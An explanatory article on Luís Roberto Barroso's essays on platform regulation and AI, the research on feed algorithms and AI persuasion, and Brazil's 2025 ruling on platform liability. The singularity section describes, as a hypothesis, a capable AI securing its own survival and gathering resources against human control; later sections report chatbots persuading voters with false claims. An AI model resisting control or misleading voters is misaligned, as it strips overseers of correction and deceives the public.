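# Luís Roberto Barroso on artificial intelligence, digital platforms and democracy

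## Barroso's career and his 2023 essay on social media and democracy

Luís Roberto Barroso (born 1958) is a Brazilian constitutional lawyer and a former justice of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, which rules on the constitution and can bind all lower courts. He studied law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, where he is a professor of constitutional law, and at Yale. Before he became a judge, he was an attorney for the state of Rio de Janeiro and ran a law firm that specialised in public law. President Dilma Rousseff nominated him to the court in 2013. He presided over it from September 2023 to September 2025 and retired that October, well before the mandatory age of 75.

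Barroso has a reputation as a liberal and a progressive, and many conservatives distrust him. In July 2023 he told a students' congress that "we" had defeated Bolsonarism, the movement around former president Jair Bolsonaro. He apologised, but opponents still cite the remark as proof of bias. Much of his writing on social media concerns methods he associates with Bolsonarism.

His interest in the subject is partly practical. From 2020 to 2022 he presided over the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. The 2018 campaign had moved from television and radio to social networks, and Barroso (2022) recalled in *Hate, Lies, and Democracy* that neither legislation nor precedent was ready for it. For the 2020 municipal elections the TSE set up a programme that spread accurate information widely, focused on inauthentic behaviour (bots, fake profiles,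 hired trolls) more than on what posts said, and paid for media education. In 2021 the fight shifted to the voting machines, which Bolsonaro and his allies accused of enabling fraud, and the TSE asked the STF to investigate the president over those claims. Barroso judged the battle won, "but only provisionally", and gave no figures for what the programme had achieved. His caution proved justified on 8 January 2023, when a crowd that refused to accept Bolsonaro's electoral defeat stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF.

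### Article 19 and the earlier articles

The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, governed platform liability throughout these years. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The victim of a defamatory video, for example, could send the platform an extrajudicial notice (a complaint without a court order), and the platform could remove the video under its own terms of use. If it refused, it owed damages only if the victim then obtained a court order identifying the video and the platform failed to comply. Article 21 made an exception for intimate images published without consent, for which a notice from the person shown was enough. The STF narrowed Article 19 in 2025.

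Barroso was at first cautious about regulating platforms. In *Revolução tecnológica, crise da democracia e mudança climática* (2019), which appeared in English in 2020, he wrote that platforms were understandably reluctant to become private censors, that state interference with speech was always risky, and that no legal remedy was fully effective or politically simple. He thought the internet had so far encouraged "tribalisation", with groups of settled opinion talking to themselves, rather than the wide and reasoned public debate people had hoped for. He nonetheless warned against treating this as inevitable, and pointed to digital government in Estonia and to Iceland's online consultation on a new constitution.

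By January 2022 Barroso saw a consensus for regulation and preferred self-regulation by the platforms within a basic legal framework set by the state. He added that a democracy that had got rid of state censorship should not accept private censorship in its place, so platforms that removed posts under their own terms owed users transparency and fairness. The detailed scheme came from his daughter, the lawyer Luna van Brussel Barroso, whose *Liberdade de expressão e democracia na Era Digital* (2022) divided platform regulation into the three levels that the two of them proposed together a year later.

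### Why democracies are vulnerable

Their joint essay, *Democracy, Social Media, and Freedom of Expression* (2023), came out in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*. A later Portuguese version, *Democracia, mídias sociais e liberdade de expressão* (2023), includes a short chapter on new developments.

Barroso and Barroso begin with authoritarian populism, which they argue feeds on promises that democracy has failed to keep. They sort the resulting frustration into three kinds. Political frustration comes from electoral systems in which people feel they have no voice. Social frustration comes from poverty, stagnant or falling incomes and growing inequality. Cultural frustration is a conservative reaction against the progressive agenda of recent decades on the rights of women, black people, gay people, religious minorities and indigenous peoples, and on environmental protection.

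Populist leaders exploit all this with similar methods in different countries. They speak directly to supporters, lately through social media; they bypass or co-opt legislatures, the press and civil society; and they attack constitutional courts or fill them with submissive judges. In this account, social media is an instrument and an aggravating factor. The authors say explicitly that platforms did not create disinformation, hate speech or attacks on democracy. In their view, the change was that anyone could publish without an editor and almost without liability, and the platforms' business model then made things worse.

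A sceptic can accept the first half of this argument and still doubt that removing harmful content from social media would change the populist vote much, because lost jobs and cultural resentment may be driving it.

### Private legislators and their algorithms

Barroso and Barroso argue that platforms, which once presented themselves as neutral spaces, exercise all three powers of a state. A platform legislates when it writes its terms of use, acts as an executive when its algorithms distribute and moderate posts, and judges when it decides how the rules apply to a given user. A social media company holds all three of these powers, which constitutions separate and subject to procedures, and decides for itself what procedure to offer its users. The comparison has limits, since a platform cannot imprison anyone and people can leave it, but it explains why Barroso and Barroso later ask for reasons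 and appeals, which are standard in public law.

They then distinguish two jobs that algorithms do. Recommendation algorithms choose what each user sees. These algorithms record each user's activity on the platform, combine it with the behaviour of similar users, and predict which item will keep that person there longest. Each response is used in the next prediction, so the targeting improves with use. The authors argue that a system built to maximise engagement ends up provoking strong emotions, including anger, because people engage more with polarising and provocative material.

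Moderation algorithms mostly use one of two methods to look for posts that break the rules. One is hash matching, which gives a text, image or video that moderators have already rejected a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints. It works fairly well against child sexual abuse images, because the same images circulate repeatedly and companies share a database of them. It works badly against hate speech and disinformation, which people can reword endlessly. Users can also alter a file to escape a match.

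Predictive filters assess material that nobody has labelled yet. A machine-learning system trains on examples of forbidden and permitted posts, then estimates which group a new post belongs to. These systems handle context poorly. The essay's example is a breast-cancer awareness campaign on Instagram, where the filter classified nudity as pornography and removed the pictures, although their purpose was obviously legitimate. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, overturned the removal of the Brazilian user's pictures. Filters can also absorb prejudices from their training data, which auditors struggle to find because the datasets are so large.

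Platforms handle too much content to do without automated moderation. According to the essay, Facebook took moderation measures against 105 million posts in the last two months of 2020, and YouTube received 500 hours of video a minute. Barroso and Barroso caution legislators that punishing a platform for every isolated error would push it to abandon automated moderation, which would let more abuse through. They add that very short removal deadlines would make it rely more on filters that make mistakes.

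### Free speech as a reason to regulate

Lawyers usually defend strong protection for speech on three grounds. Open discussion helps a society search for the truth, voters need a free flow of ideas and information, and expressing oneself is part of human dignity. Barroso and Barroso accept all three, but argue that an algorithm designed to increase engagement undermines truth when it circulates fabricated news, democracy when it promotes calls for a coup, and dignity when it spreads threats and racism. These values can therefore also justify regulating the system that distributes speech.

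This is the essay's boldest step, and a critic in the American free-speech tradition would resist it. Such a critic would treat the three grounds as reasons to distrust any authority that decides which speech serves truth or democracy, and would add that the state has its own interests in the answer. The authors partly concede the point, since they write of searching for the "possible truth", never an absolute one, and expect people to keep disagreeing about hard cases. They therefore want regulation to focus on procedures that reduce errors and that users can accept as legitimate even when they dislike the result.

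### The proposal

The 2023 essay favours regulated self-regulation, in which the state sets standards and platforms write and apply the detailed rules under the supervision of an independent committee. Government representatives would hold a minority of the committee's seats, and the rest would go to business, universities, technology organisations, users and civil society. The essay does not specify who would appoint the members or what penalties they could impose. These omissions matter because, as the Portuguese version notes, the choice of supervisory authority was among the most disputed points in Brazil's main platform bill, PL 2630/2020, which its rapporteur withdrew in May 2023 on the day set for the vote.

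The first of the three levels is liability for users' posts. Barroso and Barroso reject strict liability, under which a platform is liable for everything its users publish, as potentially destructive, and note that no democracy has adopted it. They also reject liability after an extrajudicial notice as a general rule. A platform that risks damages each time it rejects a complaint has an incentive to delete anything a court might find unlawful, which means lawful speech is removed too. They consider the court-order rule of Article 19 the best balance of the rights involved, "although it may admit exceptions".

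What exceptions? A footnote supplies the answer, and it speaks for Luís Roberto Barroso alone. At a Unesco conference in February 2023 he had proposed a graduated rule:

- For criminal conduct, the platform should remove the content on its own initiative.
- For clear violations of rights, such as intimate photographs shared without permission or breaches of copyright, it should act as soon as the affected person gives notice.
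- In all other cases, above all where there is reasonable doubt, it should remove content after the first court order.

The footnote goes considerably further than the text above it. Its approach is appealing largely because it reserves judges for doubtful cases, where the risk of over-removal is greatest. But "criminal conduct" is a broad category in Brazil, where the penal code makes defamation and insult crimes, and people disagree about exactly these matters. Removal without a complaint also depends on predictive filters, which the essay has just described as unable to take context into account. A closed list of grave crimes would reduce both problems, but the footnote doesn't include one.

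The second level consists of procedural duties that apply to everything a platform moderates. The platform would have to publish clear terms, the sanctions it uses, the division of work between people and machines, and the accuracy of its automated decisions. More sensitive data would go only to supervisors and approved researchers, to protect privacy and trade secrets. Independent auditors would test the algorithms for accuracy, bias and explainability. When a platform removes a post, it would have to tell the user which clause the post broke and offer an internal appeal. The rules would have to apply equally to everyone, with any special treatment for public figures written into the terms. A platform would be liable at this level only for systemic failure, not for a single wrong decision.

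The third level sets minimum duties for six categories of especially harmful speech: disinformation, hate speech, anti-democratic attacks, cyberbullying, terrorism and child pornography. The authors admit that all but child pornography are hard to define and largely subjective. They therefore let each platform write its own working definitions, within international human rights standards, and expect platforms to reach different results. The supervisors would check that the terms of use prohibit all six categories and that the recommendation and moderation systems are trained to deal with them.

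Platforms would also have to act against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the use of bots and fake accounts to amplify a message. Barroso and Barroso observe that a post recommending kerosene for Covid-19 does limited damage if twenty followers see it but becomes a public health problem once it reaches thousands. As the example shows, they attribute the harm more to amplification than to the post itself. This requirement is the part of their plan closest to what the TSE did in 2020.

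Disinformation fits least well among the six because much false speech is lawful, and a duty to moderate it requires private companies to suppress speech the state could not ban. Letting each company choose its own definition reduces this problem but makes the duty harder to enforce.

### Do the algorithms spread lies and radicalise people?

The essay's account of how engagement algorithms affect people relies mainly on books and policy articles and cites no experiments. Researchers have since run several large experiments, with mixed results.

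There is little doubt that falsehood spreads well. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. Twitter also had no engagement-ranked timeline for most of that period, so people seem able to produce this pattern without much help from an algorithm.

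There is better evidence that ranking adds hostility. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed several hundred users in 2023 with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% showed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. These findings are close to what Barroso and Barroso describe.

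It is less clear that such feeds change what people believe. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) moved a random share of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, the opposite of what the essay suggests would happen. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a similar number of users and found no effect on any of eight attitudes, which is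 some evidence against the echo-chamber thesis.

These null results deserve weight, but a major limitation is that Meta, which owns both platforms, had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter in that period. The ordinary algorithm may therefore have looked better than it usually was. Three months is also a short time to undo attitudes formed over years, and an experiment on individuals cannot detect changes in how parties and newspapers behave once everyone depends on the same feeds.

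Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Seeing less of this content warmed users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back, apparently because users kept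 following the activist accounts it had introduced to them. This may explain part of the null result on Facebook, where the researchers could only switch the algorithm off. Hostility between parties did not change significantly in the 2023 X experiment either, so the experiment is better evidence that the algorithm influences opinions than that it radicalises users.

The reviews are similarly divided. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2023), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, reviewed 496 articles and found digital media associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, but also with more participation and political knowledge. The harms appeared mostly in established democracies and the benefits mostly in emerging democracies and autocracies, and most of the studies were correlational.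 Budak, Nyhan, Rothschild and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that the average user sees little false content and that exposure is concentrated in a fringe that already wants it. *International Institutions and Platform-Mediated Misinformation*, an article in the journal that published the Barrosos' essay, adds a historical reason for caution, noting that American democracy had plenty of conspiracy theories before social media and never had an age of shared truth.

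On balance, the essay's claim that engagement ranking can favour angry and divisive material is better supported than its suggestion that ranking by itself radicalises the public. This weakness affects the three levels of the proposal unequally. Users deserve a reason when a platform removes their content, whatever effect feeds have on elections, and giving researchers access to data is more valuable the less is known. The minimum duties on disinformation depend much more on the claim that ranking radicalises people.

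Nearly all of the experimental evidence is American, and Brazil differs from the United States in its reliance on WhatsApp. In a survey by Brazil's Congress that Barroso cites, 79% of the population named WhatsApp as their main source of information. People send private WhatsApp messages to each other and to groups, and no engagement algorithm selects what they see. Ventura, Majumdar, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, paid Brazilian users to avoid images, video and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Participants saw fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but they became no better at recognising them and no less polarised. Changing a recommendation algorithm would not affect how those rumours spread, though limiting forwarding might. WhatsApp had already tightened its forwarding limits in April 2020,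 when it restricted messages that had been forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

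## The essay on AI's promises, risks and regulation

In 2024 Barroso extended his argument from the algorithms that distribute speech to the systems that can produce it. He wrote the essay with Patrícia Perrone Campos Mello, a law professor who was then the STF's secretary of advanced studies. It first appeared in a Rio de Janeiro law journal as *Inteligência artificial* (2024) and opens Barroso's 2024 book on AI, platforms and democracy. Harvard's Carr Center issued an English version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in December 2024 with only Barroso's name on the cover. The *Harvard Latin American Law Review* published the essay under both names in its Spring 2025 issue, which went online in January 2026.

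The subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence*, "Something New Under the Sun", reverses a verse from Ecclesiastes. Barroso and Mello compare the current change to the invention of the printing press and worry that ethics has not kept pace with science. *Beyond the AI Hype* quotes the same verse for the opposite purpose, arguing that treating AI as wholly novel feeds the hype and overlooks lessons from earlier inventions about governing technology. Barroso and Mello also draw on history, however, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. One of their examples is the caravel, which opened up transoceanic trade and also made the slave trade easier.

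They expect large benefits. AI can find patterns in more data than any team of people could read, take over dangerous work such as mining and bomb disposal, translate, speed up drug research, improve diagnosis, adapt lessons to individual pupils and monitor pollution. They also see uses for it in the courts, under a judge's supervision.

### Six risks

Barroso and Mello begin with jobs, where they consider AI's effect most predictable. They expect AI to displace skilled and creative workers as well as people in routine jobs, and they doubt that new jobs will appear as quickly or in the same numbers. Governments would therefore have to pay for retraining and social protection. This connects to the 2023 essay on social media, because Barroso thinks economic insecurity is one of the frustrations that populists exploit. Their evidence on jobs is mostly forecasts, and some are now out of date.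 For example, they cite Frey and Osborne (2017) for the view that designers and other creative workers are relatively safe, which image generators have since made doubtful.

On military uses, their main concern is weapons that select and attack targets without human control, which they want strictly regulated or banned. That would take a treaty among states that are competing to build the weapons, because domestic AI laws will not achieve it. The European Union's AI Act, which they describe at some length, does not cover military systems.

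The essay treats mass disinformation as a present danger that deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio of real people) make worse. It identifies three separate privacy problems: companies collect personal data without consent, governments can track people with facial recognition, and the huge datasets used to train AI can leak.

The clearest example, in the section on bias, comes from Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who examined an algorithm that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Providers had spent less on Black patients because those patients had more difficulty getting care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, even if all the cost figures were correct. Barroso and Mello add a Brazilian case, in which the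 state of Sergipe suspended its facial recognition system after it led to a football fan being wrongfully detained in a stadium.

Copyright is the last of the six. AI companies train their models on songs, films and news reports, and the resulting products can compete with the people who made those works. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this, and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI. Barroso and Mello ask who should own the rights but do not answer the question.

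### The singularity and the aeroplane

After the six risks, they raise "one last concern", the singularity, by which they mean the risk that computers gain consciousness, acquire a will of their own and surpass human abilities. They suggest that systems able to improve themselves might reach a superintelligence that exceeds the best human minds in science, general culture and social skills. Nobody could be certain that it would serve human interests, they argue, though they note that someone with a low opinion of humanity might welcome it because it could deal better with poverty or environmental damage. They want national and international safety protocols to manage the risk, but acknowledge that many scientists doubt the technology will ever get that far.

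This passage probably relies too much on consciousness. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave researchers a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book on AI risk Barroso and Mello cite. Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A very capable system pursuing a badly specified goal will tend to secure its own survival and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. It can do this without being conscious, so a regulator who waited for signs of consciousness could miss the danger.

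Barroso and Mello then report that about 700 leading AI scientists answered a survey in 2022, and that half of them put the risk of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. They borrow a question from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked whether you would board an aeroplane if the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing. Harari posed the question in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an opinion article he wrote with two technology critics. Half the engineers give the warning in that article, but all of them appear to agree on it in Barroso and Mello's version.

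The survey was more modest than either article suggests. AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. Many had no connection with what Harari and colleagues called "the leading artificial intelligence companies". To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers put most questions to a random part of the sample. The question closest to Harari's wording was how likely human inability to control future AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer among the 162 people who answered it was 10%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

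Another 149 people answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. The two medians cannot both reflect settled opinion, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggested that the difference came from chance, or from the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Still, "half" was nearly right. When the organisers asked the whole sample about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. A quarter put the chance at zero.

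Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Of the 661 who answered the loss-of-control question, 51% put the chance above 10%. On the general question about long-run effects, however, the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

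One concern is that worried people answered more often. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard, and noted that the list of venues includes no AI ethics conferences. The organisers have a fairly good reply to the first point. Seniority made little difference to the answers, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The choice of venues is harder to defend, although ethics researchers are a small part of the field.

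Other groups give different answers. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose results Grace and colleagues summarise, asked for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. A team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while 9% named misinformation. This is consistent with the other surveys, because someone can think extinction 5% likely and worry more about something happening now. But it makes the aeroplane comparison a poor guide to what worries most AI researchers.

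The analogy is also weak because an engineer's estimate of a crash would draw on stress tests and accident records, and nobody has anything comparable for AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Barroso and Mello could accept this and keep their conclusion. No regulator would certify an aircraft with even a 1% chance of crashing, so the case for safety rules would hold even if the risk were much lower than the surveys suggest. It would not hold if the risk were one in a million, which the surveys cannot rule out.

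### Does AI depend entirely on people?

Earlier in the essay, Barroso and Mello write that AI currently lacks self-awareness, moral judgement and even common sense, and is "entirely dependent on human intelligence to guide it". They soon qualify this with the example of AlphaZero, Google's chess program. Its developers gave it only the rules, and it trained by playing against itself. It beat the strongest chess software of the time with moves no person had taught it.

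By late 2026, the qualification describes AI better than the rule does. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing the intermediate steps and correcting many of their own mistakes. This does not show that the systems are conscious. People still decide what to build, train the models and set the objective, so "dependent" remains true in a weaker sense. But "entirely" is wrong, and the error has legal consequences. A supervisor who approves each decision can answer for it, but one who sees only the finished product of several hundred decisions cannot do so in the same way. A law that simply requires "human supervision" does not specify what either should check.

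### Why regulation is hard

Barroso and Mello compare regulating AI to working on a moving train. In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and entrepreneurs called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most advanced systems, but development continued. They note that the landline telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. The comparison exaggerates a little how much faster technology now spreads, since ChatGPT needed no new cables and reached people who already had the internet. But a legislature that spends two years on a bill still has difficulty keeping up.

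The essay treats the speed of AI's development as a reason to regulate soon, but it also warns against regulating too heavily. Severe liability could stifle innovation. Expensive compliance could protect large technology companies, even if the rules are meant to curb them, because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller competitors can't.

The companies also know far more about their systems than any regulator does, and they can turn wealth into political influence. Barroso and Mello's example is Brazil's platform bill, PL 2630/2020. When Congress was about to vote on it, Google put a link on its search page to an article against the bill, and Telegram told users that it would give the government powers of censorship. Brazil's federal police later concluded that both companies had acted abusively, which they denied. Barroso and Mello say the campaign and the lobbying led to the bill's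 removal from the agenda. Others opposed the bill independently of Google, so it is difficult to measure how far the companies were responsible.

National borders make AI harder to regulate. A company can collect data in one country, train a model in another and sell it in a third. If the rules differ widely, investment may leave the strict countries while abuses accumulate in the permissive ones. Barroso and Mello therefore want international harmonisation, but the OECD and Unesco recommendations they cite are not binding. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers of potentially dangerous models to notify the government during training and share their safety tests, but Barroso and Mello note in a footnote that it was revoked in January 2025.

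Barroso and Mello endorse what they call the prevailing view, that regulation should focus on results rather than research. This is sensible for most of their six risks. A biased hiring system does its damage when an employer uses it, and a rule aimed at hiring leaves laboratories alone. The approach works poorly for the singularity, because once people can no longer control a system, it is too late to regulate the result. The useful checks come before and during training. The aeroplane comparison supports this, since aviation authorities act before a crash. Barroso and Mello ask for safety protocols against this risk, but they never reconcile them with their preference for leaving research alone.

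### The aims and the guidelines

The proposals have three aims. To defend fundamental rights, regulation should protect privacy, prevent discrimination and safeguard what they call cognitive freedom, meaning a person's ability to decide without manipulation that exploits fear or prejudice. To protect democracy, it should counter disinformation, hate speech and attacks on institutions such as the storming of the US Capitol in 2021 and of the government buildings in Brasília in 2023. For good governance, they offer five guidelines on which they think an "overlapping consensus" exists:

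- AI should serve the common good, with its benefits shared fairly.
- Public authorities, scientists, companies, universities and civil society should all take part in governing it.
- Users should know when they are dealing with an AI system and roughly how it works, and should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and contest it.
- Systems should be safe against internal error and outside attack, with records that let an investigator trace how they were built.
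- People should supervise AI, and a person or a company should always be legally responsible for what it does.

It is hard to object to any of these guidelines, but they don't rank the values, name a regulator or set penalties. They also offer no specific answer to two of the six risks, weapons and copyright. Where Barroso and Mello are precise, they may be stricter than they intend. They write that AI cannot use personal data without explicit consent, whereas Brazil's data protection law accepts several other legal grounds. Applied literally, their rule would stop most companies from training a language model on the open web, because nobody has asked the people mentioned there for permission.

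### A deepfake of a candidate

Suppose that three days before an election, a fake video of a mayoral candidate accepting a bribe is spreading through WhatsApp groups. A supporter of the candidate's rival made it with a commercial video generator.

The principles resolve much of this case. Protecting democracy justifies a legal response because the video deceives voters about a fact that matters to their choice. The video also uses the candidate's face and voice without consent. The company that supplies the generator should have made its output recognisable as synthetic and kept records that help investigators trace it. The supporter cannot shift responsibility to the machine, because it must rest with a person or a company.

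Barroso and Mello distinguish developers, deployers, users and final recipients, and observe that their responsibilities differ, but they don't say how. A court would still have to decide whether the company owes damages alongside the supporter, and whether it matters that the supporter got around the company's attempt to block such videos. If the supporter used a downloadable model on a home computer, there may be no company able to label the video. The principles also don't determine who may order the video's removal or how quickly, and three days leaves little time for a trial. They leave open how to treat satire, too. An obvious parody of the candidate also uses a face without consent, but Barroso and Mello warn against private censorship. And a candidate caught by a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake, in which case quick removal would hide the truth from voters.

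The TSE resolved some of this for the 2024 municipal elections, after Barroso had left its presidency. It banned synthetic audio or video that imitates a person to help or harm a candidate, even if the person imitated gave permission. Violators can lose their registration or office. The court only has to decide whether a video is synthetic, not whether it misleads anyone, so the ban also covers harmless uses.

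### Can AI change votes?

Barroso and Mello call electoral disinformation "a worrying reality" and cite Brexit, the American election of 2016 and the Brazilian one of 2018. All three votes took place before convincing deepfakes were easy to make, so they are not evidence of what deepfakes do. A footnote cites more relevant evidence from the research group AI Forensics, which found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave misleading answers to 30% of basic questions about elections in Germany and Switzerland. This harm did not require a malicious actor, and a ban on deepfakes would not prevent it.

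AI researchers share the worry. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information through AI, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios. But most of these researchers are experts on building AI and have no special knowledge of how people vote.

Experiments give better evidence, though most test conversation rather than fake video. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The conversations shifted preferences more than political video advertisements usually do. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it false. Hackenburg, Tappin,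 Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions made the models considerably more convincing but less accurate, while tailoring the message to the individual mattered less.

This last result is evidence against one fear in the essay, that AI will manipulate people mainly through microtargeting. The other results support a broader version of that concern. The effects in a real election are probably smaller, because an experimenter can pay people to have a political conversation and a campaign usually can't. Even so, the experiments suggest that Barroso and Mello may have concentrated on the wrong product. The chatbots in these studies impersonated nobody, and requiring an AI system to identify itself would not stop it from making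 false claims.

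## The Supreme Court's ruling on platform liability

While Barroso and Mello were writing about AI, the STF was deciding when platforms must pay for harm caused by their users' posts. Barroso presided over the judgment and voted in it. On 26 June 2025 the court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 of the Marco Civil is partly unconstitutional because it gives too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Since then, Article 19's court-order rule has applied only to some kinds of content and some services.

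### A fake profile and an Orkut group

The STF's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes the two appeals behind the ruling. In the first, someone created a Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account there, and used it to insult several people. The impersonated person reported the profile through Facebook's complaints tool, but Facebook left it up. A small-claims court refused to award damages but ordered Facebook to delete the profile, which it did. A higher panel awarded damages, reasoning that Facebook should have acted on the complaint. Facebook appealed to the STF, arguing that it owed nothing under Article 19 because it had obeyed the court order.

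The second appeal concerned Orkut, a social network that Google has since closed. Users had set up a group to insult a teacher, whom they called "ugly" and "unbearable". The teacher complained, but Orkut decided that the group broke neither the law nor its own policies and refused to delete it. A court ordered the deletion and awarded damages, which the company contested on the same ground as Facebook.

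The STF set different rules for fake profiles and insults. A company can usually find out whether a profile is fake, but whether an insult is unlawful depends on context, and two judges may well disagree about it.

### Barroso's vote

The judgment opened on 27 November 2024 with the vote of Dias Toffoli, the rapporteur in the Facebook appeal (the justice who prepares the case and votes first). He wanted to strike down Article 19 and extend Article 21, which covered only intimate images, to unlawful content in general. A platform that ignored a victim's notice would be liable. The law firm BMA notes that he proposed strict liability at that point, so the victim would not have to prove fault. Itabira Online reported that Luiz Fux, the rapporteur in the Orkut appeal, also considered a notice sufficient.

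In his vote on 18 December 2024, Barroso agreed with the rapporteurs that Article 19 protected too little, but he wanted to keep part of it. According to Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*, he would still require a court order for crimes against honour and civil offences, while a notice would be enough for other crimes. He also proposed a duty of care for a short list of grave content, under which platforms would be liable only for systemic failure.

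Brazil has three crimes against honour: falsely accusing someone of a crime, damaging someone's reputation, and insult. Barroso kept the court order requirement for these crimes to protect freedom of expression. A mayor accused of corruption can call the accusation defamatory, and a platform has no means of investigating the mayor. If the platform risked having to pay damages for leaving the post up, it would probably delete it. According to the STF's summary, the final ruling makes the exception for much the same reason, to keep criticism online even when it is uncomfortable for its target.

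A July 2025 newspaper column, *Dissidentes na era digital*, credits Barroso with the compromise that prevailed. This is mostly right, but the majority went further than he had on civil offences, deciding that a notice could be enough for a platform to be held liable unless the offence was against someone's honour.

### The four regimes

The court set out its rules in a "thesis", a numbered text that lower courts must apply until Congress passes a new law.

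The court-order rule in Article 19 still applies to offences against honour. A platform may remove an insult after a complaint, but it owes damages only if it disobeys a court order. Once a court has found a statement offensive, however, every social network must remove identical posts when notified, without a new order. Article 19 also still covers email, closed video meetings and private messages. This is a large exception in Brazil, where much political material circulates on WhatsApp.

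For other crimes and unlawful acts, a platform may now have to pay for the damage if it leaves content up after receiving an extrajudicial notice, which is a complaint made outside the courts. The same applies to accounts reported as fake, so Facebook would now risk liability from the moment the victim in the first case complained.

The court applied a stricter rule to paid promotion and bot networks, presuming the platform liable even if nobody had complained. According to the court's summary, the platform approves the advertising it sells, so it can be presumed to know what the ads contain. The platform avoids liability if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to remove the content.

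The last regime is the duty of care. Platforms must immediately remove content that amounts to one of the grave crimes on a closed list:

- attacks on democracy, including attempted coups;
- terrorism;
- encouraging suicide or self-harm;
- incitement to discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sexuality or gender identity;
- crimes against women because of their sex;
- sexual crimes against vulnerable people and serious crimes against children;
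- human trafficking.

A platform breaches this duty only through systemic failure, meaning that it did not adopt adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. The thesis defines adequate measures as those that provide the highest level of safety the state of the art allows for that type of service. Failing to prevent or remove a single post does not establish a breach, although the notice rule still applies to that post.

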